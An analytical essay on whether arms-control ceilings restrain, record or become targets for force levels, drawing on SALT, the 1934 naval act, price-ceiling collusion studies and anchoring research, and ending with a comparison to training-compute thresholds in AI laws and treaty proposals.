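The United States also retired many launchers that no limit required it to give up. At Vladivostok, Kissinger had told Brezhnev that the United States would reach 2,400 by keeping old B-52s and Polaris submarines alongside the new weapons. Instead, the Navy took its last Polaris missiles off duty in February 1982, and the active B-52 fleet shrank from 422 at the end of 1974 to 263 at the end of 1985. The Air Force began to deactivate its 1960s Titan II missiles in 1982 and had 17 left at the start of 1986. Neither the Polaris nor the Titan II missiles had MIRVs, so retiring them did not make room under the limit of 1,200. The Pentagon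 carried out the retirements it had planned before Vladivostok.

The Soviet Union made far more exchanges. To reach 950 submarine launchers under the 1972 rules, it needed to trade in 210 older ones, since it had begun with 740. Norris and Cochran count 209 SS-7 and SS-8 missiles, the old ICBMs that Lodal had expected to go, and all of them were gone by the end of 1978. In the 1980s three further groups of weapons followed:

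- **SS-11 ICBMs:** The Soviet Union retired 70 in 1985, when it deployed the first 45 SS-25s, a new mobile missile with one warhead. By October 1986 it had 72 SS-25s and had removed 72 SS-11s to make room for them.
- **Yankee submarines:** The navy withdrew these 1960s boats as new Typhoon and Delta IV submarines arrived. It rebuilt one to test a large cruise missile and converted at least one other into an attack submarine, so removing a vessel from the SALT count did not always mean scrapping it.
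- **Bison and Bear bombers:** The air force destroyed 15 Bisons by cutting off their tails and leaving them in full view at an airfield. It also retired at least ten older Bears as a new model with cruise missiles entered service.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*, an aide to Senator Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat who supported the limits, said that the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to comply and the United States had dismantled 48. The American figure is the sixteen missiles on each of the three Poseidon submarines. The Soviet figure can mislead, because new weapons replaced most of the old ones and the launcher total barely changed.

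That total was in dispute. Poindexter acknowledged that Moscow was still dismantling MIRVed weapons according to SALT procedures, but said it had exceeded the limit on launchers. Senator Steve Symms, an Idaho Republican, used two standards in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*. He said that the Soviet Union might have passed the 2,504 launchers it had when it signed the treaty, and that it was "grossly exceeding" the ceiling of 2,250.

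Symms was right about 2,250, but a promise not to undercut an unratified treaty could reasonably mean staying at or below 2,504. Whether the Soviet Union met that standard could depend on a few dozen aircraft. The Soviet government said it had converted other Bisons into tankers, 15 by the end of 1985 and 30 a year later, but Washington kept counting them as bombers because nothing on the outside of the aircraft confirmed the change. The estimate of about 2,470 from the SIPRI tables is below 2,504 with or without the disputed aircraft, though such estimates could easily be off by 30.

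Symms also objected that the SS-25 could carry MIRVs. The Soviet Union was only two below the limit of 820, so counting the first 45 SS-25s would have raised its total to 863. Arkin and colleagues list the missile with a single warhead. The Reagan administration still considered the SS-25 a violation, because the treaty allowed only one new type of ICBM and the administration regarded this missile as a second.

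### The 131st bomber

The United States finally broke a SALT II limit with an old aircraft. The Air Force was fitting its B-52s to carry long-range cruise missiles, and each converted bomber took one of the 1,320 places it shared with MIRVed missiles. The number of bombers it could convert therefore depended on the number of missiles:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| MIRVed ICBMs | 550 |
| MIRVed submarine missiles, after the 1986 retirements | 640 |
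| All MIRVed missiles | 1,190 |
| Places left under 1,320 | 130 |
| Total with the 131st bomber | 1,321 |

The retirement of the two submarines had created ten of those 130 places. (The second of them, the *Nathaniel Greene*, formally left service on 16 December, after the bomber arrived, but the official count evidently treated it as gone already.)

The Air Force already had 98 B-52Gs with cruise missiles and was converting the newer B-52Hs. In August the expected date for the 131st conversion was moved from 11 November to late December, apparently to keep the issue from interfering with a possible summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. But workers pushed the aircraft out of its hangar at Kelly Air Force Base in Texas on 12 November. Norris and colleagues date the technical violation to that moment, but the administration held that the bomber would count only when it joined its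 unit.

In a second memorandum under the same title, Poindexter told Reagan that the date was "somewhat arbitrary". He recommended the end of November, before NATO's ministers met in early December. The bomber landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on 28 November with no cruise missiles on board.

Reagan could have stayed within the limit cheaply by dismantling one more Poseidon submarine. That would have freed sixteen places, enough to raise the number of bombers allowed to 146. Two such submarines were due for expensive overhauls that fiscal year, a natural time to retire one. Reagan's advisers unanimously recommended overhauling both and deploying the bomber without retiring anything to compensate. A Defense Department paper attached to Poindexter's memorandum described the deployment as a response to Soviet violations, including the SS-25 and the excess launchers.

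The bomber hardly mattered militarily, since the twelve cruise missiles it could carry under its wings were about a thousandth of the American strategic arsenal. Supporters of the limits were more worried about what the Soviet Union might do once it was free of them. Senator Nunn said that Moscow would gain a military advantage because it could produce more missiles in the near term. American intelligence had estimated in 1985 that the Soviet Union would have about 16,000 strategic warheads in 1994 if it observed SALT II through 1990, but about 21,000 if it abandoned the treaty in 1986. On 5 December the Soviet government announced that it had every reason to consider itself free of its commitments but would keep to the treaty "for the time being".

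In August 1986, before the breach, the House had voted 225 to 186 to forbid spending on weapons that would exceed the SALT limits, but the Senate agreed only to urge the president to comply. The following year's defense law provided no money to overhaul another Poseidon submarine, the *Andrew Jackson*, and the Navy retired it in April 1988.

Reagan campaigned against SALT II in 1980, calling it "fatally flawed" because its ceilings allowed both sides to enlarge their arsenals substantially, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1986. Critics had earlier made the same complaint about the Vladivostok accord. Under Reagan, the United States added 152 of the 154 MIRVed missiles that SALT II still allowed, and nearly all of its cruise missile bombers.

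### More warheads on each launcher

The launcher totals do not show the largest change in both forces. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat, had warned of something similar on 3 August 1972, the day Jackson offered his amendment. Muskie supported the ABM Treaty and hoped both countries would now suspend some of their offensive programs. The United States had developed MIRVs largely to get through missile defenses, and the treaty kept those defenses very small. But the Senate had just taken up a military procurement bill that continued the build-up. Muskie said that arms control agreements had too often "simply accelerated the arms race in areas not covered by the formal agreement" (Congressional Record, 1972).

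SALT counted launchers, so the test is what happened to the number of warheads on them. The following figures, for the end of each year, come from Norris and Cochran:

| | 1972 | 1974 | 1979 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US launchers | 2,167 | 2,106 | 2,086 | 1,957 |
| US warheads | 7,873 | 9,587 | 10,800 | 12,386 |
| **US warheads per launcher** | **3.6** | **4.6** | **5.2** | **6.3** |
| Soviet launchers | 2,207 | 2,423 | 2,548 | 2,506 |
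| Soviet warheads | 2,573 | 2,795 | 6,571 | 10,108 |
| **Soviet warheads per launcher** | **1.2** | **1.2** | **2.6** | **4.0** |

From 1974 to 1986, the combined number of US and Soviet launchers fell slightly, from 4,529 to 4,463, while the number of warheads rose by 82 percent, from 12,382 to 22,494.

This series is widely used. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) took its data on both forces from a later edition. The launcher figures differ a little from the treaty's because they include FB-111s and old Soviet submarine missiles but leave out stored B-52s. The 1990 edition misprints the Soviet launcher totals for 1972 and 1986, so the table uses the sums of their parts, which agree with the totals in Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*.

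The warhead figures are less certain, especially for American bombers, whose loads depended on secret war plans. The Pentagon published lower estimates of 7,650 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1974, and 9,000 and 7,000 at the start of 1981. These also show modest American growth and very rapid Soviet growth. Norris and Cochran (1997) later revised their Soviet totals in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, but by at most 2 percent for the four years in the table.

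The growth since 1974 came from different parts of the two forces:

| Warheads added, 1974 to 1986 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 221 | 4,833 |
| Submarine missiles | 1,808 | 2,248 |
| Bombers | 770 | 232 |
| **Total** | **2,799** | **7,313** |

Most of the American increase was at sea, where the Navy replaced Polaris missiles with Poseidons and Tridents. In 1981 alone it removed 80 Polaris and 16 Poseidon missiles and added 40 Tridents, which left it with 56 fewer submarine launchers but 80 more independently targetable warheads, counting each Polaris as one warhead. On land, the first ten MX missiles went into Minuteman III silos at the end of 1986. This raised the number of warheads in each silo from three to ten without changing any of the SALT II totals, because the treaty counted one MIRVed missile per silo before and after.

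The Soviet increase was mostly on land and followed the course Kissinger had described to Nixon before the 1972 freeze. The Soviet Union had 189 fewer ICBM launchers in 1986 than in 1974 but four times as many ICBM warheads. The 818 ICBMs with MIRVs made up a third of all Soviet launchers and carried about 5,840 warheads, 58 percent of the Soviet strategic total. SALT II would have allowed at most 6,152 warheads on missiles of the existing types, so the Soviet Union had reached 95 percent of that limit. It would have come closer if 150 of the silos had held six-warhead SS-19s instead of four-warhead SS-17s.

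SALT II had one kind of direct limit on warheads, a maximum for each type of missile, and it seems to have held. Some American officials suspected that the SS-18 carried as many as fourteen warheads rather than the permitted ten, because in three tests the missile had released ten and then maneuvered as if to release more. Four extra warheads on each of 308 missiles would have added 1,232 to the Soviet total. A Defense Intelligence Agency official said in April 1985 that the Soviet Union had never tested the missile with more than ten warheads and would run a great risk by deploying it with more.

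At the end of 1985 the United States had about 12,000 warheads, roughly 1,000 more than Kissinger had forecast in 1974. The Soviet Union had about 10,000, between his 1974 forecast of 8,000 or 9,000 and his 1979 forecast of nearly 12,000, although he may have counted bomber weapons differently.

Muskie was right about the direction of the build-up. It is harder to say whether the agreements accelerated it, because the United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, two years before the first SALT limits. His warning also applied to weapons the agreements did not count. By early 1986 the United States had about 100 nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines and planned to have 758. The SALT II protocol's restrictions on these weapons would have expired at the end of 1981, and Washington refused to include them in new proposals.

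The Soviet Union had 276 Backfires, although American intelligence had by then cut its estimate of the bomber's range by about a third. It also had 441 launchers for the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that it began deploying in 1977. SALT did not count the SS-20 because the missile's range was about 5,000 kilometers, and land-based missiles counted only if their range was above 5,500.

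## Whether a ceiling can cause expansion

In early 1986 the Soviet Union had 818 MIRVed ICBMs, two below its limit. If Soviet planners had wanted 1,000, the limit kept them 182 short. If they had wanted only 610, the number for which the CIA had firm evidence in 1974, the limit may have led them to build 208 more. They may also have wanted 818 all along. American satellite photographs could not have shown which was true, because the silos would have been the same in all three cases.

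A match is also weak evidence when negotiators set the limit close to an existing program, as the United States did with 1,320.

### A simple model

Some algebra helps to separate the cases. It needs four quantities:

- **q** is the number of launchers a state ends up with.
- **q\*** is the number it would choose if there were no agreement, given its military needs and its budget.
- **C** is the ceiling.
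- **λ** (lambda) is the political price of falling short of the ceiling, relative to the cost of having a force of the wrong size. If nobody minds a shortfall, λ is zero.

The state picks q, which cannot exceed C, to make this sum as small as possible:

(q − q\*)² + λ(C − q)²

The first term is the penalty for having more or fewer launchers than the state wants, and the second is the penalty for looking weaker than the agreement allows. Squaring penalizes large gaps disproportionately.

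When q\* is below C, the minimum is where the derivative equals zero:

2(q − q\*) − 2λ(C − q) = 0, so q = (q\* + λC) / (1 + λ)

The result is a weighted average of the number of launchers the state wants and the ceiling. If the ceiling is 2,400, the state wants 2,100 and λ is 0.5, then q = (2,100 + 1,200) / 1.5 = 2,200, so the ceiling has added 100 launchers. When q\* is above C, both terms shrink as q rises toward C, so the state builds up to the ceiling and stops there, whatever λ is.

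| Force wanted (q\*) | Political price (λ) | Force built (q) | Effect of a ceiling of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0 | 2,100 | none |
| 2,100 | 0.5 | 2,200 | 100 more |
| 2,100 | 2 | 2,300 | 200 more |
| 2,500 | any | 2,400 | 100 fewer |

A state below its ceiling fills λ/(1 + λ) of the headroom, which is a third when λ is 0.5. Lowering the ceiling therefore reduces the state's force even if the state was never going to reach the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2,250 instead of 2,400, the state in the second row would build 2,150 launchers instead of 2,200.

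The formula also implies that a state never fills a ceiling higher than the force it wants. To get from 610 missiles to 818 under a limit of 820, λ would have to be 104, which is hard to believe. A nearly full ceiling would then suggest that the limit had held the state back. But this depends on the assumption that the political cost rises with the square of the gap below the ceiling. A president whom opponents accuse of accepting second place may suffer nearly as much from a gap of 20 launchers as from one of 200. If each missing launcher instead adds the same political cost, μ, the state builds q\* + μ/2 or stops at the ceiling, whichever is lower. With q\* at 2,100 and μ at 600, it builds exactly 2,400.

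The model also treats q\* as fixed, although q\* depends on what the rival has. A ceiling that constrains the rival may lower q\*, but planners may raise it if they assume the rival will build to its ceiling.

### Three tests

The three effects of a ceiling should leave different traces:

| Effect | Plans made before the limit | Reasons for particular programs | After the limit lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
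| Restraint | above the ceiling | officials cut or delay weapons to comply | the force grows |
| Record | at or below the ceiling | the weapons go ahead on their own merits | nothing changes |
| Target | below the ceiling | officials buy or keep weapons to reach the number | the force shrinks, or the state stops replacing what it added |

A plan made before the limit is the closest we can get to observing q\* directly. A budget is better evidence of a government's reasons than a speech is, because a political penalty affects the force only if it leads someone to buy or keep a weapon.

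All three tests can mislead. Governments draw up plans with negotiations in mind, and the Pentagon's plan for 1,450 MIRVed missiles came up in the debate only when the administration had an accord to defend. Existing weapons are cheap to keep, so a force that grew to meet a target may shrink slowly. By the time a limit lapses, the state may also want a different force for unrelated reasons.

### The launcher ceiling

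The tests agree for the United States. Its program before Vladivostok came to between 1,976 and about 2,250 launchers, and in early 1986 it had 1,928 in service. Even with the lowest plan as q\*, the formula gives 1,928 only if λ is negative. Ford declared an obligation to stay up to the ceiling, but the Navy and Air Force still retired old weapons. Stored bombers brought the treaty total close to 2,250, but the record contains no evidence that the Air Force kept them to fill a quota.

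The Soviet Union was above the 2,250 ceiling from the start and never came down to it, but it did keep its total at about 2,500. Bonita Dombey, an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, therefore used 2,504 as the effective Soviet limit in her projections with and without SALT (Dombey 1986, in *Forgoing SALT*). In 1974, American forecasters had thought 2,600 launchers most likely without an agreement, so the restraint amounted to perhaps 100 launchers.

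Arkin and colleagues expected the Soviet Union to retire most or all of its SS-11 and SS-13 missiles whether or not a treaty required it. Dombey thought launcher limits might make both countries retire some old weapons earlier. On this evidence, the ceiling changed the timing of retirements more than the eventual size of either force.

### The limits on MIRVs

The treaty limit restrained the American MIRV force less than the totals suggest. The October 1974 plan was for 1,286 missiles, the later limit was 1,200, and the force stopped at 1,198. The plan exceeded the limit by 86 missiles, but the program was running late, so in 1985 the treaty was reducing the force by only the 16 missiles on the *Sam Rayburn*.

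The combined limit of 1,320 held back bombers too. Within six months of Reagan's decision to drop SALT, the Air Force had deployed the 131st converted bomber, which broke the limit. If the Air Force had been converting bombers only to fill its allowance, it would have had no reason to convert that one. This evidence is not quite decisive, since Reagan's advisers also presented the deployment as an answer to Soviet violations. A better measure of the restraint is how many warheads the United States could cheaply add without the limits. Dombey estimated that it could have about 2,000 more by 1990, for only $1.1 billion over six years, if it kept old Poseidon submarines and put cruise missiles on more B-52s.

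The first two tests are nearly useless for Soviet missiles, because Moscow published neither its plans nor its reasons. But Dobrynin's remark at Vladivostok that the Soviet Union would not want more than 200 MIRVed heavy missiles suggests that the ceiling became a target. If he meant it literally, the Soviet Union was allowed 308, more than it wanted, and built all 308, so Kissinger was wrong to bet that neither country would use the extra freedom.

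However, a remark made during a negotiation doesn't establish what forces were planned, and the counting rule offers a simpler explanation. Every SS-18 counted as MIRVed however many warheads it carried, so putting multiple warheads on only 200 of them would not have freed any of the 820 places. The rule removed a reason to leave any of these missiles with one warhead.

### After the limits lapsed

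The figures in START I, the next strategic arms treaty, allow a rough version of the third test. In the treaty's memorandum of data, the two governments declared their forces as of 1 September 1990, almost four years after the United States broke SALT II.

| | Early 1986 | September 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| US MIRVed missiles | 1,198 | 1,222 |
| Soviet MIRVed ICBMs | 818 | 744 |
| Soviet launchers | about 2,470 | 2,500 |

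Neither country greatly exceeded its old limit. The United States was 22 missiles over its limit of 1,200. The Soviet Union was 76 below its limit of 820, because it had removed 163 SS-17s and SS-19s and deployed 89 SS-24s, a new missile with ten warheads. The number of warheads on Soviet ICBMs rose slightly, from 6,420 at the end of 1986 to 6,612.

If SALT had been holding back a large Soviet program, some of that program should have appeared by 1990. None did, which is evidence against strong restraint. But the fall to 744 doesn't show that 820 had been a target either. Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to reduce military spending, and both governments were negotiating a treaty with much lower limits, so they might soon have had to remove any missiles they added. Soviet goals in 1990 are therefore a poor guide to those of 1984.

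### The 1985 estimate for 1994

American intelligence had expected something quite different. In June 1985 Robert Gates and Lawrence Gershwin of the National Intelligence Council told two Senate subcommittees how Soviet forces might develop by the mid-1990s. Arkin and colleagues worked out the warhead totals for 1994 from their testimony. The low case assumes that the Soviet Union would keep to SALT II through 1990, and the high case that it would break out in 1986:

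| Soviet warheads in 1994 | Low case | High case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 10,400 | 12,850 | 2,450 (24%) |
| Submarine missiles | 4,200 | 5,650 | 1,450 (35%) |
| Bombers | 1,600 | 2,350 | 750 (47%) |
| **Total** | **16,200** | **20,850** | **4,650 (29%)** |

On these figures, SALT II was a real but loose restraint that would keep the Soviet arsenal 4,650 warheads smaller. The Soviet Union had about 10,100 warheads in 1986, and even in the low case it would add some 6,100 in eight years, more than half of the growth in the high case.

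The testimony that Dombey quotes supports a different reading. The witnesses said that the Soviet Union could reach 16,000 to 21,000 warheads with no limits, though the upper figure would take "a substantially greater commitment of resources". They added that without limits it would not necessarily go beyond 12,000 or 13,000. That is fewer than the low case in the table, which assumes that limits stayed in force until 1990. On this reading, the estimate is mainly about what Soviet factories could produce, and Soviet intentions mattered more than the treaty did.

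Pentagon officials were less worried. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told a House committee in June 1986 that dropping SALT would not fundamentally affect the size of either country's forces. The administration, which was giving up the limits, argued that the existing balance and the weak Soviet economy ruled out a major build-up. In 1974, by contrast, an administration defending limits had forecast huge Soviet forces without them.

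For the first few years Perle was closer to the truth. Dombey had combined CIA and Pentagon figures to estimate that, without limits, the Soviet Union would have at most 14,300 warheads in 1990 and 21,100 in 1996. It declared 10,271 in September 1990. START's rules undercounted bomber weapons, but 162 bombers could not have carried enough of them to account for the difference of about 4,000. Nobody can check the figures for 1994, because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

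The SALT ceilings therefore restrained the two sides modestly and often just recorded what they already had or planned, but none clearly became a target. Congress, however, had turned an earlier ceiling into a target forty years before Vladivostok.

### A treaty limit written into law

The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited the tonnage of American, British and Japanese warships. In the Vinson-Trammell Act of 27 March 1934, the U.S. Congress (1934) set the composition of the Navy in each limited category "at the limit prescribed by those treaties". It authorized a new aircraft carrier, 99,200 tons of destroyers, 35,530 tons of submarines and enough aircraft for "a treaty navy". The program totaled 102 warships over eight years, according to *The Vinson‐Trammel Act*.

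The Navy had been well below its limits. The treaties allowed it 1,186,000 tons, and at the end of 1933 it had 1,038,660, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1966). But 288 of its 372 ships were old enough that the treaties allowed their replacement. The rest totaled 708,550 tons, 60 percent of the limit.

The reasons given for the program are also consistent with the treaty ceiling serving as a target. When critics in the House objected that the bill put no limit on spending, its supporters replied that the policy was to build up to treaty strength and that cost was secondary. President Franklin Roosevelt, trying to calm the public, described the aim as a navy "up to and not beyond" the treaty limits (Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*). The Act also allowed the goal to fall with the ceiling. If a new agreement set lower limits, the president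 could suspend enough construction to comply, except on ships already being built when the Act passed. In the model's terms, Congress had made λ very large, at least on paper.

The expansion was only on paper at first, because the Act appropriated no money. Roosevelt pointed out that it did not pay for "a single additional United States warship" and that later Congresses would have to decide. The United States had also spent twelve years under the Washington limits without building up to them. The U.S. Senate had passed an earlier building bill by 44 votes to 21, but the House did not act on it. By 1934, however, the Navy's ships were old, Japan and Britain had been building cruisers, and the Depression had made shipyard jobs attractive. In 1933 Roosevelt had set aside $238 million of relief money for the Navy, which paid for 32 vessels. The treaties gave Congress a number to aim at, but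 they do not explain why Congress decided to adopt a target in 1934.

The treaty limits stopped guiding the Navy's size when the treaties expired in 1936. Congress raised the Navy's authorized strength above the old limits in 1938 and again in 1940. The U.S. Congress' *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940) added 70,000 tons of submarines, twice the amount authorized in 1934. The standard for the Navy's size was now the combined strength of hostile navies. Because war was approaching, this expansion is weak evidence of what the Navy would have built in a calm decade without treaties.

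The same law later produced the opposite result. Because it allowed the Navy to replace old ships automatically, unused authority accumulated as the ships of the Second World War aged. By January 1965 the Navy had unused authority to build 3.3 million tons of warships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. This ceiling did not become a target, probably because no rival was building up to a matching ceiling and few people outside the Navy and Congress knew the figure.

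The comparison with SALT is imperfect. The United States had scrapped 31 battleships and battle cruisers under the Washington treaty, so most of its later room to build came from aging ships rather than from a ceiling set above its forces, and much of the program replaced worn-out vessels. The treaty also set a 5:5:3 ratio of capital ships and carriers for the United States, Britain and Japan, and a country that fell below its share gave up part of an advantage it had negotiated. Vladivostok, by contrast, gave the United States only a right to equality.

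The Washington treaty also encouraged expansion in ships it did not limit. Total cruiser tonnage had no limit until 1930. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan used the money and shipyards no longer needed for battleships to build cruisers and smaller ships. Within six years Japan had built or begun a larger tonnage of modern cruisers than the United States. This buildup resembles the growth of warheads under SALT's launcher limits more closely than anything in the 1934 Act does.

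### Price ceilings

Economists can study far more ceilings than historians of arms control can. They ask whether a legal maximum price gives sellers a number to converge on. In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without discussing it. To do that, they must each expect the others to charge the same price, and an official maximum is an obvious candidate, or "focal point".

Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, tested this with American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped interest rates. As with the 818 missiles, the reason for being at the limit was unclear. A bank that charges exactly the maximum may want to charge more, or it may be matching its competitors at a rate above what competition would produce. Using a statistical model to distinguish the two, they concluded that collusion at non-binding ceilings was common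 in the early 1980s and weakened by the end of the decade, as banks began to compete nationally.

*Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?* (Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan, 2024) reports that the cap was 18 percent for about four-fifths of issuers. It also reports Knittel and Stango's finding that the margin between card rates and banks' cost of funds was higher in states with fairly tight caps than in states with none.

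But Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan have evidence that weak competition explains much of the pattern. They used a Federal Reserve survey of roughly 200 banks a year from 1975 to 1982. In 54 percent of the reports, a bank's highest and lowest card rates were both 18 percent. Banks whose lowest rate was below 18 percent were free to move it in either direction, but they did not lower it at all when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates. Banks passed on about 30 percent of such a cut on personal loans, which were under the same legal caps, and about 45 percent on car loans. Card issuers apparently had little need to compete on price with or without a cap. The cap may better explain why so many chose 18 percent than why rates were high.

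An earlier draft of the credit card study, *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, found that collusion was less likely where the ceiling was higher. In the model above, a higher ceiling always causes more expansion, because the shortfall is larger. If states behave like banks in this respect, λ falls as the ceiling rises out of reach, and a very high ceiling causes no expansion.

Two recent studies of gasoline make the focal-point effect more credible. In *The impact of price ceiling regulation*, Gatsios, Genakos and Papadokonstantaki (2026) could observe which filling stations a new ceiling constrained, which is equivalent to knowing q\*. They compared price changes across stations over time. The constrained stations cut their prices, as the law required, but the ceiling became a target for the others, which raised theirs. Among these unconstrained stations, those better placed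 to collude raised prices faster and ended closer to the ceiling.

*Price Caps and Coordinated Effects* (Martin and Verboven, 2026) studies daily prices at about 3,000 Belgian fuel stations from 2016 to 2019. Many stations charged exactly the cap or a round discount from it. The caps constrained only a small share of stations and led many others to coordinate on higher prices. The paper estimates that removing the caps would lower prices by about as much as the collapse of an explicit cartel.

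Laboratory experiments have not reproduced the effect. After earlier experiments failed to find it, *Collusion through price ceilings?* (2011) reported on markets designed to make it as likely as possible. Collusion was no more common with a ceiling than without one, and prices were close to what theory predicts for sellers who do not cooperate. The paper suggests that economists may need to reinterpret the field studies. Alternatively, tacit collusion may take longer to develop than a laboratory session allows, whereas the owners of neighboring gas stations may watch each other's prices for years. The 2026 gasoline studies are harder to dismiss than the credit card evidence, especially the one in which researchers could identify the unconstrained stations.

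Price ceilings differ from arms control mainly in who gains. A filling station benefits when its competitors also raise their prices to the cap, but the United States did not benefit when the Soviet Union built up to a limit. A seller can also raise a price without spending anything, though it may lose some customers, while a missile submarine costs billions of dollars. Both differences should make weapons ceilings weaker targets than price ceilings. The filling stations may be more like the two countries' military establishments than the countries themselves, since each establishment could use the other's growth to defend its own budget.

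### Anchoring in negotiation

Experiments on anchoring bear on whether the 1974 numbers kept later offers close to them. In the most famous one, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. Anchoring in general has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues put four other anchoring questions to 36 groups totaling more than 6,000 people and found large effects.

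Negotiators can be susceptible too. *First Offers as Anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) found that whoever made the first offer in mock negotiations generally did better. The advantage disappeared when the other party concentrated on its own goal, or on what its opponent would do if the talks failed.

SALT negotiators routinely did both. Each delegation's staff had spent years calculating what its own government needed and what the other might build without a treaty. Unlike a number from a rigged wheel, the Vladivostok launcher ceiling also carried information about the actual Soviet force. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that anchoring did much to keep the SALT II ceiling high. They may apply better to people who had no detailed plans to compare with the number, such as the reporters and voters who heard Ford describe 2,400 as a level that American forces had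 to maintain.

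## How much room AI compute thresholds leave

Laws and treaty proposals on AI mostly state their thresholds in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that it predicts its data better, and each adjustment takes a known amount of arithmetic. The total is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a standard unit, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. A real run might achieve 40 percent of that speed, so 25,000 H100s would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

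Regulators chose compute for much the same reasons that SALT negotiators chose launchers. Both tracked what mattered reasonably well, and outsiders could hope to check them. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and more compute consistently produced stronger models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that checking is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and the most advanced models need thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that they can reliably find a 10-megawatt data center, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by satellite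 because of its large cooling equipment.

Training compute has since become a worse measure of a model's strength, as launcher counts did for arsenals once missiles carried several warheads. Developers now get much of their improvement from synthetic data and further training after the first stage, and Epoch AI notes that regulations often don't count the compute this takes. Efficiency gains also let developers build an equally strong model with fewer operations.

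### Triggers in current law

A threshold can be a trigger, above which duties such as reporting apply, or a cap, above which the law forbids the activity. The SALT ceilings were caps. The main AI laws use triggers:

| Law | Trigger (FLOP) | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 |

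*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported the EU figure in April 2025. The two American figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule of January 2025, had also used 10^26. The number may simply have carried over from one text to the next, as 1,320 did between Vladivostok and SALT II.

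None of these laws limits how large a model can be. The laws in California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the California law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and if that threshold were a cap, every new model above it would be illegal.

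### Caps in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open, while the other four, all from 2025, propose caps. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button". The highest caps are in *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

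| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP per second) | Licensing or monitoring above (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The strictest proposal also caps post-training, the further training of a model after the first stage, at 10^23. Without this separate cap, a developer could keep improving an existing large model.

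The speed limits restrict how fast hardware can work, regardless of how much total compute it performs. About 10,000 H100s at full speed perform 10^19 operations a second, and about 100,000 perform 10^20. A system running at 10^20 would perform 10^27 operations in under four months, but one running at 10^19 would need more than three years. If the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applied to the machines used for training, it would therefore be a tighter constraint than the cap on total compute.

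A compute cap limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs, so a country that has trained one model at the cap can train a hundred more of the same size. SALT's main ceilings instead limited the number of launchers and mostly left open how much each missile could carry. The closest SALT equivalent to a compute cap is the limit of ten warheads on each SS-18.

Unlike a launcher ceiling, a cap on training can also let a country that is already above it keep what it has. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap working weapons to get down to 2,400. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training but let people keep using current AI systems.

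### How large the largest runs are

The room under these caps depends on the size of the largest training run so far, which is hard to establish. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published internal company data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to the summary of his post in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art.

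According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that outsiders often overestimate the company's training compute and that many of its models used far less than 10^26. Kaplan thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data need a lot of it.

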